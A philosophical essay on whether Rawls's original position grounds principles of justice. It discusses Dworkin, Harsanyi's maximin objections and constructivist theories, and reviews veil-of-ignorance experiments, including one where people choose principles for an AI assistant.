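Dworkin notices that a contract gives every party a veto, because it requires everyone's agreement. The veil of ignorance makes this easy to miss, since all the parties would use their vetoes in the same way. A theory that takes some goal as fundamental, such as the highest average welfare, gives no reason to grant individuals a veto. The best distribution would be whichever one best served the goal, and the parties' agreement to it would add nothing to the case for it. If a theory instead takes duties as fundamental, such as a duty to obey God's commandments,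 it gives no reason to let people settle their duties by consulting their interests. Dworkin concludes that the deeper theory behind the contract must start from rights, since only such a theory holds that individuals have interests they are entitled to protect if they wish.

Since the parties do not know what they want in life, the basic right cannot be a right to pursue any particular aim. A right to life, which Dworkin suggests as a way of understanding Hobbes, would require the parties to know they valued security above everything else. The basic right cannot be a right to liberty in general, because the parties know they may have interests that only restrictions on other people's liberty can protect. It also cannot be a right to particular liberties, such as taking part in politics, because Rawls presents these as results of the agreement. Dworkin is left with equality. In the original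 position, nobody can get better terms by being stronger or having more popular opinions than the others. He concludes that Rawls's theory rests on a right to equal concern and respect in the design and administration of political institutions.

People who accept the right to equal concern and respect can disagree about what it requires. One may think that equal opportunity is enough, while another wants equal incomes and a third wants to maximise average welfare, counting everybody's welfare on the same scale. Dworkin treats the original position as a way of testing these proposals. He supposes that institutions fail to show equal concern when powerful people favour their own class or ideals, whether they realise it or not. The parties in the original position cannot do this, because they do not know their class or ideals. The right itself is a condition of being in the original position,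 so the parties do not choose it.

If Dworkin is correct, the principles are just because the right requires them, and the parties' choice is evidence of what it requires. Dworkin calls the right "natural", meaning that no legislation, convention or hypothetical contract creates it. He says that on the constructive model we assume the right in order to see how well it unites and explains our political convictions, which distinguishes his view from the tracking version, though the two may sound alike.

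Rawls called the suggestion ingenious but did not adopt it. He thought that rights, duties and goals were all parts of larger ideals, such as the ideal of citizens as free and equal, and preferred to call his theory "conception-based" or "ideal-based". The difference matters little for the question of grounding, because on both views the parties' choice draws out the consequences of something we already accept.

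### Four senses of "already held"

Rawls's answer about the conditions of the original position covers both those we accept and those we could come to accept, and these are very different. A person may already hold a conviction in at least four senses:

- she avows it, and would say so if someone asked her;
- it follows logically from things she avows, whether or not she has noticed;
- she has a disposition to judge in accordance with it, though she may never have put it into words;
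- she would accept it if she reflected carefully on her other convictions.

Rawls has dispositions in mind when he compares the sense of justice to knowledge of grammar, which lets native speakers reject badly formed sentences even if they can't state the rules. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin distinguishes a modest and an ambitious form of this idea. In the modest form, a community relies on certain principles so much that it could not abandon them without changing how it argues about politics. In the ambitious form, the principles are innate in all human beings. Dworkin relies only on the modest form.

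Suppose a woman chairs an allotment society with a long waiting list. She says that nobody should get a plot because of whom they know. But the society lets members pass their plots on to relatives, and she has never seen anything wrong with this, since she got her own from an aunt. Someone asks her which rule she would choose if she did not know whether any of her relatives had a plot. She realizes that she would make everyone use the waiting list. Her answer follows from a principle she had already stated and a rule she already knew, but she has still learned something, because she had never considered the two together. If it has always annoyed her when people save places in a queue for their friends, she may also have been disposed to judge this way for years.

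Then a member dies, and his widow, who dug the plot with him for thirty years, asks to keep it. The chairwoman is sure that she should, although that would mean giving someone a plot because of whom she married. Logic alone cannot settle this, because the chairwoman's convictions now imply both that the widow should keep the plot and that she should not. The chairwoman imagines that she might be either the widow or the person at the top of the waiting list, and decides that a plot should go first to whoever has worked on it, and then to the next person waiting. She has never stated this principle or acted on it before, and she has had to give up her old one as she first stated it. If she already held the new principle, it was only in the sense that her other convictions would lead her to it on reflection.

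### People who do not share the starting convictions

An argument that starts from convictions people hold is of no use against those who do not share them. R. M. Hare, in a 1973 review of Rawls's book, called the method a kind of subjectivism, because whether Rawls was right seemed to depend on whether his readers agreed with him. Dworkin lists Hare among the critics who seem to read Rawls on the natural model. He denies that the constructive model implies scepticism or relativism, because the people who use it are sincere in their convictions and will condemn political systems that offend the deepest of them.

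An argument's conclusion can apply to people the argument would not persuade. Someone who reasons from her own convictions that slavery is unjust can think it unjust everywhere, including in societies where nobody would accept her premises. She may have no argument that would persuade a slave owner there. An intuitionist is not much better off, since telling the slave owner that he is blind to a moral truth will not persuade him either.

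Rawls does not claim universal reach for his later theory. In 1985 he says that justification is addressed to people who disagree with us, and so must begin from something we and they both accept. In a 1997 essay he considers people who reject democracy because it conflicts with their religion, or because they think only an autocrat can secure certain values. He calls such doctrines politically unreasonable and says that within political liberalism "nothing more need be said". This candid answer gives those people no reason to change their minds.

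Some of Douglas's contemporaries were still open to argument. Many professed to believe the Declaration of Independence, with its claim that all men are created equal, and Lincoln tried to show them that they were already committed to a principle incompatible with slavery. Douglas replied that the signers had meant only white men. Lincoln needed a further argument for a wider reading to persuade someone who had always understood the words as Douglas did. But many people had probably never asked themselves whom the words covered, and Lincoln might persuade them by making them ask.

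Bird-Pollan, in *Rawls*, argues that Rawls has not shown that even his own readers share the convictions his theory starts from. Kant tried to prove that people are rational and therefore committed to treating one another with respect. According to Bird-Pollan, Rawls relies on Kant's view of rationality without attempting the proof. Rawls's appeal to democratic culture partly answers this objection, but that culture also includes the idea that people deserve whatever they can earn, which fits badly with the difference principle.

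Rawls offers his conception of justice as a basis for willing agreement, without claiming that it is true. Joseph Raz objected in 1990 that anyone who recommends principles as principles of justice is claiming that they are true, or at least sound. This seems right, but it does not refute the articulating version. Someone who believes the starting convictions and learns what follows from them has a reason to think that the conclusion is true, not merely that she is committed to it. If the conclusion is hard to believe, she may instead begin to doubt the convictions. Someone who never held the convictions learns only what other people are committed to.

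### Whether correcting convictions reveals them

The chairwoman ends with a different principle from the one she began with, so it seems odd to say that the procedure revealed her convictions. Rawls sometimes treats a clash between principle and conviction as a reason to ask whether we really hold the conviction. But as Dworkin points out in *The Original Position*, we may still hold the conviction however calmly we reconsider it, and the method permits us to drop it anyway.

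A better reply is that we correct convictions by means of other convictions, and we are surer of some than of others. In Dworkin's example, most people think it more plainly unjust for a state to execute its own innocent citizens than to kill innocent foreign civilians in war, and would be readier to change their minds about the civilians. We also expect a principle to appeal to us in its own right. Suppose someone showed that our everyday moral judgements all serve to keep one class in power. Dworkin says that this would discredit the judgements, unless a more respectable principle also fitted them, and would not recommend class rule. A person therefore starts with convictions, more confidence in some than in others, and some sense of what makes a principle acceptable. If these together determine which conviction she should give up, she was, in a good sense, already committed to the result.

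Sometimes our convictions will not determine which principle we should adopt. The chairwoman might have been equally sure that connections should not count and that the widow should keep the plot. She could then have kept her principle and put the widow on the waiting list, and on reflection she might have been just as satisfied with that. In that case her convictions would not have committed her to either rule, and she would have been making up her mind instead of finding out what she already thought. The procedure would still have shown her that she could not keep both convictions unchanged.

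The same thing is likely to happen where our convictions about justice are weakest, and Rawls thinks they are weakest about the distribution of wealth. So it is easier to believe that we already held his principle of equal liberty than that we already held the difference principle.

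## Whether the conditions of choice already contain the principles

Someone with no settled convictions about how to distribute wealth might hope to find an answer in the parties' choice. Suppose a society has three groups of equal size, and people can choose between three sets of institutions for it. The numbers below measure how well life would go for each group's members.

| Society | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Average |
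|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 12 | 15 | 11 |

The choosers do not know which group they will belong to. Harsanyi's chooser assumes that she has an equal chance of being anyone and tries to maximise her expected well-being, so she picks A, which has the highest average. A chooser who follows maximin picks B, because nobody there falls below 7. A third chooser, like someone who holds one of the mixed views on Rawls's list, wants the highest average that leaves nobody below 6, so she rejects A and picks C.

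None of the three can favour herself, since none knows who she will be. They disagree because the theorist has given them different rules for choosing. A defender of the difference principle therefore has to explain why the parties should follow maximin.

### Where the rule comes from

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, traces Harsanyi's rule to Laplace, who treated possibilities as equally probable when there was no evidence to separate them, and Rawls's to Abraham Wald's work on maximin. Peres also describes two rules that political philosophers rarely discuss. Under Leonard Savage's rule, a person works out how far each option could leave her behind the best alternative, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. A could leave her at most 3 behind, which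 would happen if she were in the worst-off group and could have had 3 more in B. B could leave her 11 behind and C could leave her 7 behind, so she picks A without using any probabilities. Under Leonid Hurwicz's rule, she gives some weight to an option's best outcome and the rest to its worst. She picks B if the weight on the best outcome is less than 0.2, C if it is between 0.2 and about 0.22, and A if it is higher. So Rawls's refusal to let the parties use probabilities does not by itself lead them to B.

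In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), Harsanyi argues that maximin is irrational. A New Yorker has to choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago, which she can take only if she flies there the next day. The worst possible outcome of taking the Chicago job is dying in a plane crash, so if she follows maximin she must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much she wants the job.

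Rawls defends maximin only for unusual situations like the parties', where the worst outcomes are intolerable and gains above the minimum matter little. Harsanyi replies that maximin gives sensible advice only where it nearly matches the advice of maximising expected utility. The example of the three societies supports him. If life at 6 were almost unbearable, and life at 22 hardly better than life at 7, the numbers would be wrong, because they are supposed to measure how well people's lives go. With corrected numbers, Harsanyi's chooser might also pick B. If the numbers were incomes, and each doubling of income improved a life by the same amount, she would pick C.

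Rawls also objects to probabilities that do not rest on evidence. Harsanyi thinks that nobody can avoid them. If someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if he loses, you treat the result you bet on as at least as likely as the other. In the same way, Harsanyi says, a party who follows maximin acts as if she were certain, or nearly certain, to end up worst off. Suppose a chooser maximises expected well-being and thinks she is equally likely to be in the middle and best-off groups. She would prefer B to both alternatives only if she put her chance of being in the worst-off group, which contains just a third of the people, above seven in nine.

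There may be other reasons for caution, though. Peres points out that we expect people to be prudent when they decide on behalf of others, and Rawls compares the parties to trustees. A guardian who stakes a child's inheritance on a very good bet and loses it has wronged the child, even if the same bet would have been sensible with her own money. But this defends maximin by appealing to what people owe one another, not to what is rational for someone pursuing her own interests.

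Harsanyi's rule may have a moral basis too. In a footnote, he allows that his assumption of equal chances might express a "purely moral principle", that we should give everyone's interests the same weight to begin with. Someone who thinks equal concern means attending first to the people who have least will describe a different chooser. According to the essay *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism*, neither side wins this dispute, because the argument for maximin is not compelling and adding up everyone's well-being is only one of many ways of combining it that a correct morality might require.

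Both men also judge the rules by their results. Harsanyi imagines a doctor with two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle would give the drug to the second patient, and counts this against it. Rawls replied in 1974 that maximin was not meant for small-scale decisions. Harsanyi answered that a society makes the same choice about hundreds of thousands of patients when it allocates medical staff and resources.

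Rawls openly says that he wants to define the original position so that it gives the desired solution. This is legitimate because reflective equilibrium allows people to adjust the conditions of choice in light of their convictions. According to a note in Revista IDEES, readers often mistakenly think that rational choice theory determines the conclusion of the original position.

A procedure adjusted to give known results may still be informative about other cases. A thermometer maker marks the freezing and boiling points of water, where she already knows the correct readings, and then relies on the instrument for temperatures in between. We could similarly adjust a choice procedure to fit our convictions about slavery and religious persecution. But in any society much like ours, Harsanyi's chooser and the chooser who picked C would probably also reject slavery and persecution, so we cannot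 use these convictions to decide which chooser to trust about wealth.

### A dilemma for constructivists

People who use the original position only to work out their existing convictions can accept that moral views went into its design. But constructivists such as Milo, and Rawls in 1980, hold that the outcome of the procedure makes principles correct, so they need to justify the conditions of choice. If they give moral reasons, such as that the worst off have the first claim on society's help, those reasons already seem to make the principles correct. If they give no moral reasons, it is unclear why the outcome should have more moral authority than, say, a choice made by left-handed people.

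The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version of this dilemma to Russ Shafer-Landau, who argues that a procedure without constraints gives arbitrary results, while a procedure with constraints depends on something nobody has constructed. Mark Timmons adds that constructivists cannot choose between rival procedures without begging the question. The three societies illustrate his point, since each chooser's rule leads to a different principle, and each principle is correct according to the procedure that produced it.

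Rawls discusses a related puzzle in his lectures on Kant, who seems to know what a constructivist morality will look like before doing the reasoning that is supposed to produce it. Rawls answers that constructivism describes how the soundest moral doctrine would look once set out after careful reflection. This explains how a philosopher can know the result in advance, but it leaves open whether the result is correct because of the procedure or because of the reasons behind it.

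### Letting moral reasons in

A constructivist can accept that the procedure depends on reasons it did not create. Scanlon thinks that what people could reasonably reject determines what is right and wrong, but that no procedure determines what counts as a reason. He objects that anyone who tries to construct all reasons has to start by using some. Illness, for example, gives a person reason to want treatment whether or not anyone has wronged him. But to show that other people must provide the treatment, we also need Scanlon's procedure.

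This answer is attractive because the reasons it starts from need not already be claims about right and wrong. The difficulty is that people's reasons can conflict. A member of the worst-off group in A can object that she has 4 and could have had 7 in B. A member of the best-off group can object that moving to B would reduce his 22 to 11, a far larger loss than her gain. If it would still be unreasonable for him to insist on A, this is presumably because he would be better off than her in either society. But that is a view about which of them has the stronger claim, and people who disagree about justice will disagree about it.

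*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (Greif 2025) reports a different objection from Street, that theories restricted in this way do not amount to a distinct position on the nature of morality. Rawls and Scanlon can reply that they were explaining justice and wrongness, not why pain is bad.

### Standards that come with being an agent

Korsgaard thinks that people are committed to the right conditions simply because they act. A house is supposed to provide shelter, so a house with no roof is defective as a house, and we need no further value to explain why. Similarly, in her view, a person cannot be an agent at all without being held to certain standards. She must take the means to her ends and act on principles that everyone could adopt. A woman who values herself as a teacher or a mother must also value the capacity for reason that lets her value anything, and therefore value it in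 other people. If Korsgaard is right, these standards already bind everyone who asks what to do, and a constructivist does not need to borrow them from an independent moral order.

In 2006, David Enoch objected that someone might be content to be a "shmagent", who does almost everything an agent does but does not aim to meet these standards. Suppose a man is humming while the rest of the congregation sings a hymn. Someone tells him that he cannot sing the hymn without singing the words. He can agree and go on humming, unless he has a reason to sing it. Enoch thinks we would also need a reason to be agents.

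Korsgaard's defenders reply that nobody can opt out of agency as the man opts out of the hymn, because asking whether one has reason to be an agent is already an exercise of agency. Enoch answers that an activity's standards may give us no reasons even if we cannot give the activity up. A conscript may be unable to leave the army and have no reason to be a good soldier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luca Ferrero holds the more modest view that the impossibility of opting out helps defend constitutivism against this attack but does not help support a robust morality.

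Korsgaard must also explain how anyone could violate standards that a person must meet in order to act. She answers that a wrongdoer is trying to meet them but does so badly. The larger problem for a theory of justice is that the standards are very general. Most Kantians deny that anyone can derive particular duties from rational agency alone. Harsanyi's chooser is as much an agent as Rawls's, so even if Korsgaard can show that we must respect one another, it does not follow that we must prefer B to A.

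### Habermas's non-moral constraints

Rees (2020), in *Habermasian Constructivism*, agrees that Korsgaard's strategy is vulnerable to Enoch's objection, but argues that Jürgen Habermas's is better. Habermas's procedure is a discussion governed by two principles. Under the first, (D), a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in such a discussion. The second, (U), requires that they could all freely accept the consequences of everyone's following the norm. Rees classifies both principles as non-moral.

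Habermas argues for his conditions from what people take for granted when they argue seriously. Someone who tries to convince others by argument has to assume that nobody with something relevant to add is excluded and that nobody agrees only because of threats. If this is correct, Habermas does not need to start from a moral claim that people are equals.

It is harder to see how moral obligations follow from the rules of argument. A landlord who is sincerely arguing with his tenants about the rent has to listen to them, and if he threatens them he is no longer arguing. But he does not therefore have to set a rent they could all accept. He might listen, admit that they have some good points, and raise the rent anyway. Habermas can say that people cannot live together for long without justifying themselves to one another. This resembles the claim that nobody can opt out of agency, and one can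 similarly reply that a practice may be unavoidable without its rules applying to everything we do.

### Starting from a person's own values

Street tries to avoid borrowing moral reasons by starting from each person's own values. As Greif explains Street's theory, a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons. Street imagines one simple creature that values only its own survival and another that values only its own death. If they come across a poisonous plant, the first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows that the plant is poisonous. Neither creature is mistaken about its basic value, because it has no other values by which to criticise that one. A person with many values can be wrong about the facts and about which of her judgements survive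 comparison with the rest.

The rules for this comparison are supposed to come from what it is to make a judgement. Suppose Joe says that he absolutely must be home by midnight, knows that only the last train can get him there, and says he has no reason to catch it. Street does not need a moral rule to criticise him, because she would say that he has not really judged that he must get home.

Street's theory explains why a person's reasons have authority for that person, since they come from the person's own values, but it gives up the idea that everyone must reach the same result. Someone who cares above all about the worst off may have most reason to support B, someone who cares above all about total well-being may have most reason to support A, and neither need be mistaken. Street accepts this relativity, which may be tolerable in a theory of what each person has reason to do. But it is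 a serious drawback in a theory of justice, because people look to principles of justice when their values conflict.

Greif also doubts that Street can avoid making assumptions about value. Joe wants to live a long and healthy life, but he also wants to smoke. If he starts from the first value, he concludes that he should give up smoking. If he starts from the second, he concludes that he need not live so long. Street says that he should start from the value he holds more strongly, because it is more truly his. Greif argues that if Joe started from the weaker one, he would still be valuing something, only badly, so the rule about where to start is not part of what valuing is. This is a good objection, and it is much like the one about maximin, because in both cases the starting materials do not determine how to combine them. Street could drop the rule, but she would then have to accept that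 in many ordinary conflicts a person's values do not determine what to do.

### Cohen on facts and principles

In *Facts and Principles* (2003), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that every principle that depends on facts rests ultimately on one that does not. Someone might think that people should keep their promises because others cannot carry out their projects if promises are broken. Cohen says this fact supports the principle only if she also accepts a further principle, that we should help people carry out their projects. She could still believe this even if promises made no difference to anyone's projects. If the further principle depends on another fact, perhaps that people are miserable when their projects fail, then another principle must explain why that fact matters. Cohen thinks this cannot go on forever, since nobody has infinitely many convictions.

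Rawls's parties choose principles partly because of general facts, such as how higher pay affects productivity. If Cohen is right, principles chosen this way cannot be the most fundamental principles of justice. Cohen came to think that the parties would be choosing rules for regulating a society, and that people who adopt such rules have to balance justice against other aims, such as efficiency.

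A constructivist could reply that a way of reasoning connects a fact to a principle, and that this need not be another principle. Cohen can then ask why we should reason in that way, and it is hard to see how Rawls could answer without mentioning the freedom and equality of citizens. Rawls can accept this, because he says in *Political Liberalism* that we do not construct the ideas of the person and society that the procedure starts from. Cohen's argument is also about how a person's principles depend on one another. It leaves open whether the most basic of them is an independent moral truth or, as Korsgaard would say, something every agent is committed to. But if Cohen is right, the original position depends on something more basic, and the parties' choice is at most an intermediate ground of the principles.

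### Procedures as intermediate grounds

When a state takes someone's house to build a road, many legal systems entitle the owner to the price that a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. The moral reason for this test is that one owner should not bear the cost of a road that benefits everyone, but that reason does not itself fix a sum. If a buyer would have paid $300,000, the state owes her that amount, and if buyers had lost interest in houses with small gardens, it might owe her less. The imagined sale therefore helps determine what she is owed, even though there is a further reason for using it.

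Legislators and courts have adopted this test, whereas nobody has enacted the original position. Still, the example shows a gap in the first half of the constructivist's dilemma, because a procedure may contribute to the result even if there are moral reasons for using it. We have to ask whether those reasons settle the result without the procedure.

In the case of religious freedom, the conditions of choice may not already contain the principles. The conviction that nobody should design principles to favour his own faith is not itself a principle of equal liberty, and neither is the parties' unwillingness to gamble with a faith they may turn out to have. Together, though, they give a good argument for one.

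The difference principle, by contrast, gets its priority for the worst off from the theorist's instruction to follow maximin, which the parties then only have to apply. The parties' prudence would help justify the principle if maximin were plainly the rational rule, but Harsanyi has given good reasons to doubt that it is. If Rawls instead gives a moral reason for caution, he can offer the same reason for the difference principle directly.

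Even in the case of religion, someone might say that the considerations establish equal liberty by themselves, and that the parties merely put them together. The comparison with the house is imperfect. Buyers can change their tastes, and so change what the owner is owed, without anyone making a mistake, but if Rawls's parties chose differently on the same considerations, we would suspect that they had reasoned badly.

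A constructivist can concede this and say, as Milo can about slavery, that the shared standpoint grounds the principle, not the act of choosing. This is a reasonable account of how a procedure could help to ground a principle of justice, but it lends little support to the voluntarist reading because it gives no special role to anyone's will. An opponent can also say that a believer's horror of persecution is itself a reason for others not to persecute him, in which case the standpoint only helps them appreciate that reason.

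### Whether the Euthyphro question has only two answers

The house also shows why two seemingly competing explanations may both be correct. A buyer would pay more because the garden is large, and the owner is owed more because a buyer would pay more. This is not circular, because the buyer's reason for paying more is not that the state would owe that amount. Socrates' question is more troublesome because Euthyphro agrees that the gods love what is pious because it is pious. Rawls's parties choose principles for reasons other than that the principles are just, so he can say both that the parties have reasons for their choice and that the principles are just because the parties would choose them.

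On this account, justice still depends on what someone would choose. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, looks for a more radical alternative. He calls a property "Euthyphro Subjective" if things have it because of the attitudes or activities of some class of individuals, and "Euthyphro Objective" if they have it independently of any such class. Many natural law theorists used both answers, holding that some things were good independently of anyone's will, including God's, but that only an act of will could create an obligation. Walden points out that this view gives one answer for goodness and the other for obligation, so it doesn't offer a third answer for any single property.

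Walden's own proposal is a procedure that takes account of every perspective and that nobody could complete. He first considers a procedure that people repeat forever, revising its results as they go. He rejects it because we can think of even an infinite series of revisions as a single whole, and say that this whole makes things just. A complete collection of perspectives, however, is impossible, he argues, because we can recognise perspectives as perspectives only by looking at them from another one, which is not yet in the collection. He compares this to the view that there can be no set of all sets, because any supposed set of all sets could be used to form another. If he is right, there is no complete group whose attitudes make things just, but justice is still not independent of the procedure.

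Walden argues that things can still be just or unjust on this theory, even though the procedure never ends. The claim that apartheid is unjust, for example, can be true if some warrant for it would survive any amount of further scrutiny and information. Nobody can finish the scrutiny, but we can have evidence about how it would go. Similarly, mathematicians have checked Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, for numbers up to about four quintillion. This is some reason to expect the conjecture to hold for larger numbers, though it is not a proof.

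Walden makes a good case that the two answers may not be the only ones, at least if truth can consist in surviving scrutiny of this kind. But his proposal does not remove the problem about the conditions of choice. He says the procedure may discount some perspectives heavily, so someone has to decide which ones and by how much. However many people look at the three societies, and from however many points of view, they must also decide how to combine what they see, whether by averaging it or by attending first to whoever has least.

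## What people choose behind experimental veils of ignorance

Since the 1980s, researchers have put volunteers behind something like a veil of ignorance and recorded what they choose. Such experiments cannot show what grounds a principle of justice. Even if every volunteer picked the difference principle, a constructivist could say that such choices make it just, and an intuitionist could say the volunteers had recognised that it was already just. If they picked something else, both could reply that the volunteers were not ideal choosers.

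Experiments can, however, test whether the procedure brings out convictions people already had, as the articulating version of the cognitive reading assumes. If it does, people's earlier answers should give some sign of those convictions, small changes in the procedure should not change the result, and people should still accept the result when they learn their own position. These signs are not conclusive, because someone who holds a principle only in the sense that she would accept it on reflection may give no hint of it in her earlier answers.

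### Whether people held the principle beforehand

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions drawn from Rawls: that people in conditions like the original position would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report a longer series of 98 sessions, each with five students, in Canada, the United States and Poland.

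The students considered four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income (the difference principle applied to money), maximise the average, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. In the basic version, they read about these principles, passed a test on them and made four practice choices. After each choice, they drew a slip that assigned them an income class, and they earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income. Then they discussed the principles as a group, for about twenty-five minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If they agreed unanimously, the experimenters paid them from a distribution that fitted their principle, and a random draw decided each student's place in it.

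Nearly every group agreed on a principle. The seven that didn't were all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes. But only one of the 81 groups that agreed chose to make the lowest income as high as possible. Ten chose to maximise average income, and about three in four chose to maximise it while keeping every income above a floor, the rule that leads to society C in the earlier example.

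Rawls could fairly reply that he recommends maximin for different conditions. The students knew that a random draw would decide their place, and a bad draw cost them only a few dollars.

Most of the students who ended up favouring the floor principle had probably favoured it from the start. Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked the students to rank the principles four times. In the first ranking, when they had read only a brief description, 57 per cent already put the floor principle first. The share was almost the same just before the discussion, and rose to 70 per cent after the group's decision.

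This supports the articulating version, but it worried Frohlich and Oppenheimer. They wanted impartial reasoning to give the floor principle a claim to be just, and thought that if the experiments changed nobody's opinion, "we are simply reporting antecedent dispositions". They therefore stress how many students changed their minds. Between the first ranking and the discussion, 119 of 414 students switched their favourite principle, and 93 of 409 switched during the discussion and vote.

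The veil probably did not cause these changes. In some sessions, the experimenters imposed the floor principle without any discussion, though the students knew just as little about their prospects. Ten of the 50 students in these sessions changed their favourite, but the changes cancelled out, leaving 25 in favour of the floor principle, as before. This suggests that students in the other sessions moved towards the floor principle because they talked to one another or needed to agree. In 56 of the 76 unanimous groups, at least one member personally preferred a principle that the group did not choose. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had no groups that chose a principle while knowing their positions, so they could not measure the veil's effect.

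The students agreed less than their votes suggest. They set floors as low as $2,000 a year and as high as $24,000, and one student remarked that a very high floor is much the same as maximising the lowest income. Groups whose members favoured redistribution set higher floors, and support for redistribution explained 44 per cent of the variation in floors. The students may have held these views before the experiment, but they answered questions about redistribution at the end of the session, when the discussion could already have influenced them.

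### Different set-ups, different principles

*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, with over 6,000 participants, in which reasoning behind a veil led people to favour the greater good in later moral judgements. One experiment used the footbridge dilemma, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing another person into its path. Participants in the veil condition imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, and said what they would want for their own sake. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of living, compared with one in six otherwise. These participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had judged only that version. Huang and colleagues found similar effects for a medical dilemma,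 a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to charity.

The veil exercise also makes people think about probabilities and other people's points of view, either of which might have changed their judgements. To control for this, the researchers gave a comparison group the same exercise with different odds in an experiment with 735 participants. In the scenario, a self-driving car could hit nine pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Participants behind the veil imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger, and the comparison group nine in ten. The veil group later gave more utilitarian answers, which suggests that imagining an equal chance of being each person made the difference.

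*Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) reports two later studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, about who should get a hospital's last ventilator. In the scenario, a 65-year-old arrives just before a 25-year-old, and either would live to 80 if saved. Older participants tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient if they had not done the veil exercise, and to approve if they had.

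The exercise may have removed a bias that hid what the older participants really thought was fair, or it may have given them a new opinion. We cannot tell which from the study, because nobody gave a moral judgement before the exercise. The comparison group shows how people judge on average without the veil, but not what any one person in the veil group would have said without it.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. The experiments don't provide enough support for this conclusion. The instructions tell participants to assume equal chances and consult their own interests, so they describe Harsanyi's chooser, not Rawls's. The dilemmas also do little to distinguish the two choosers. The shorter of the two patients' lives lasts 25 years if the doctor saves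 the patient who came first and 65 if he saves the younger one, so maximin applied to whole lives also favours saving the younger patient. On the footbridge, the worst outcome is death either way, so maximin favours neither option.

When researchers did give people a choice between helping the worst off and maximising the total, those behind the veil were more likely to choose helping the worst off than those who knew their position. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four in a tree-harvesting game where some fields had many more trees than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible by working in the richest fields or collect trees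 for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

In four of the studies, the odds of choosing the principle that helped the disadvantaged were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high for participants behind the veil as for those who knew their fields. In the remaining study (235 participants), the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no significant effect, although participants could still see charts of the results. The word "disadvantaged" may have reminded people of something they already believed about fairness, or it may have suggested the answer. Both explanations remain possible because nobody had asked participants about the principles beforehand.

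Participants often mentioned fairness when explaining their choice, and mentioning it predicted the choice much better than their attitude to risk did. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works largely by making people think about fairness. But in one study they told participants that the other players were bots, and the veil still increased support for helping the disadvantaged. People seem to owe nothing to bots in a tree-harvesting game, so some of these participants may have been following a habit or protecting themselves.

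In different experiments, people behind the veil have favoured a high average with a floor, the greater good, and the worst off. This doesn't refute the articulating version, because the experiments asked different questions and offered different options. Someone who wants a guaranteed minimum income may also want a trolley to kill as few people as possible, and the harvesting game did not let her choose a floor. It would be more damaging if a minor feature of the set-up changed people's answers to the same moral question. The study with neutral labels gives some reason to suspect that this happens. But Frohlich and Oppenheimer removed every mention of justice from some sessions, and in others presented the payments as losses from a $40 credit. Neither change significantly affected the floors that groups set, though the comparisons involved only a handful of groups.

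People may also bring different convictions to the same veil. Michael Kurschilgen ran a laboratory experiment, described in UniDistance's *moralisches bewusstsein polarisiert fairnessurteile*, that prompted participants to state their moral views behind a veil. Doing so made them less selfish but moved their judgements of fairness further apart, in line with their underlying ideals. We should expect this if the veil reveals people's convictions and those convictions differ. The result also suggests that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups may have agreed partly because they were asked to.

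### Whether people stand by the choice

After each harvesting game, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned participants a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The most informative participants were those whose principle had helped them before but would not help them in their new field. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged chose the same principle again, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made that choice knowing their fields. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, only 29 per cent of those behind the veil repeated their choice, as did 33 per cent of those who had known their fields.

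The comparison between 66 and 30 per cent probably exaggerates how much the veil strengthens people's commitment. A participant who knew she had a poor field might have chosen to help the disadvantaged simply because she was one of them, so it isn't surprising that she changed her mind when she got a rich field. Participants behind the veil could not have had that motive. More of them may have chosen the principle because they already cared about fairness, and those who mentioned fairness were more likely to keep it. This fits the articulating version, but the second study took participants only about eleven minutes on average, and the extra round was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by keeping the principle. People may also stick that briefly to an opinion they have just formed, such as one they give a canvasser about a bypass they had never heard of.

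In some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's sessions, students corrected spelling mistakes in difficult passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The experimenters paid them for each correction, then taxed high earners to bring low earners up to the floor. Of 105 students who worked under the floor principle, 68 ranked it first before they started and 66 did after three rounds of work and taxes. Neither those who paid the taxes nor those who received the money turned against the principle in significant numbers.

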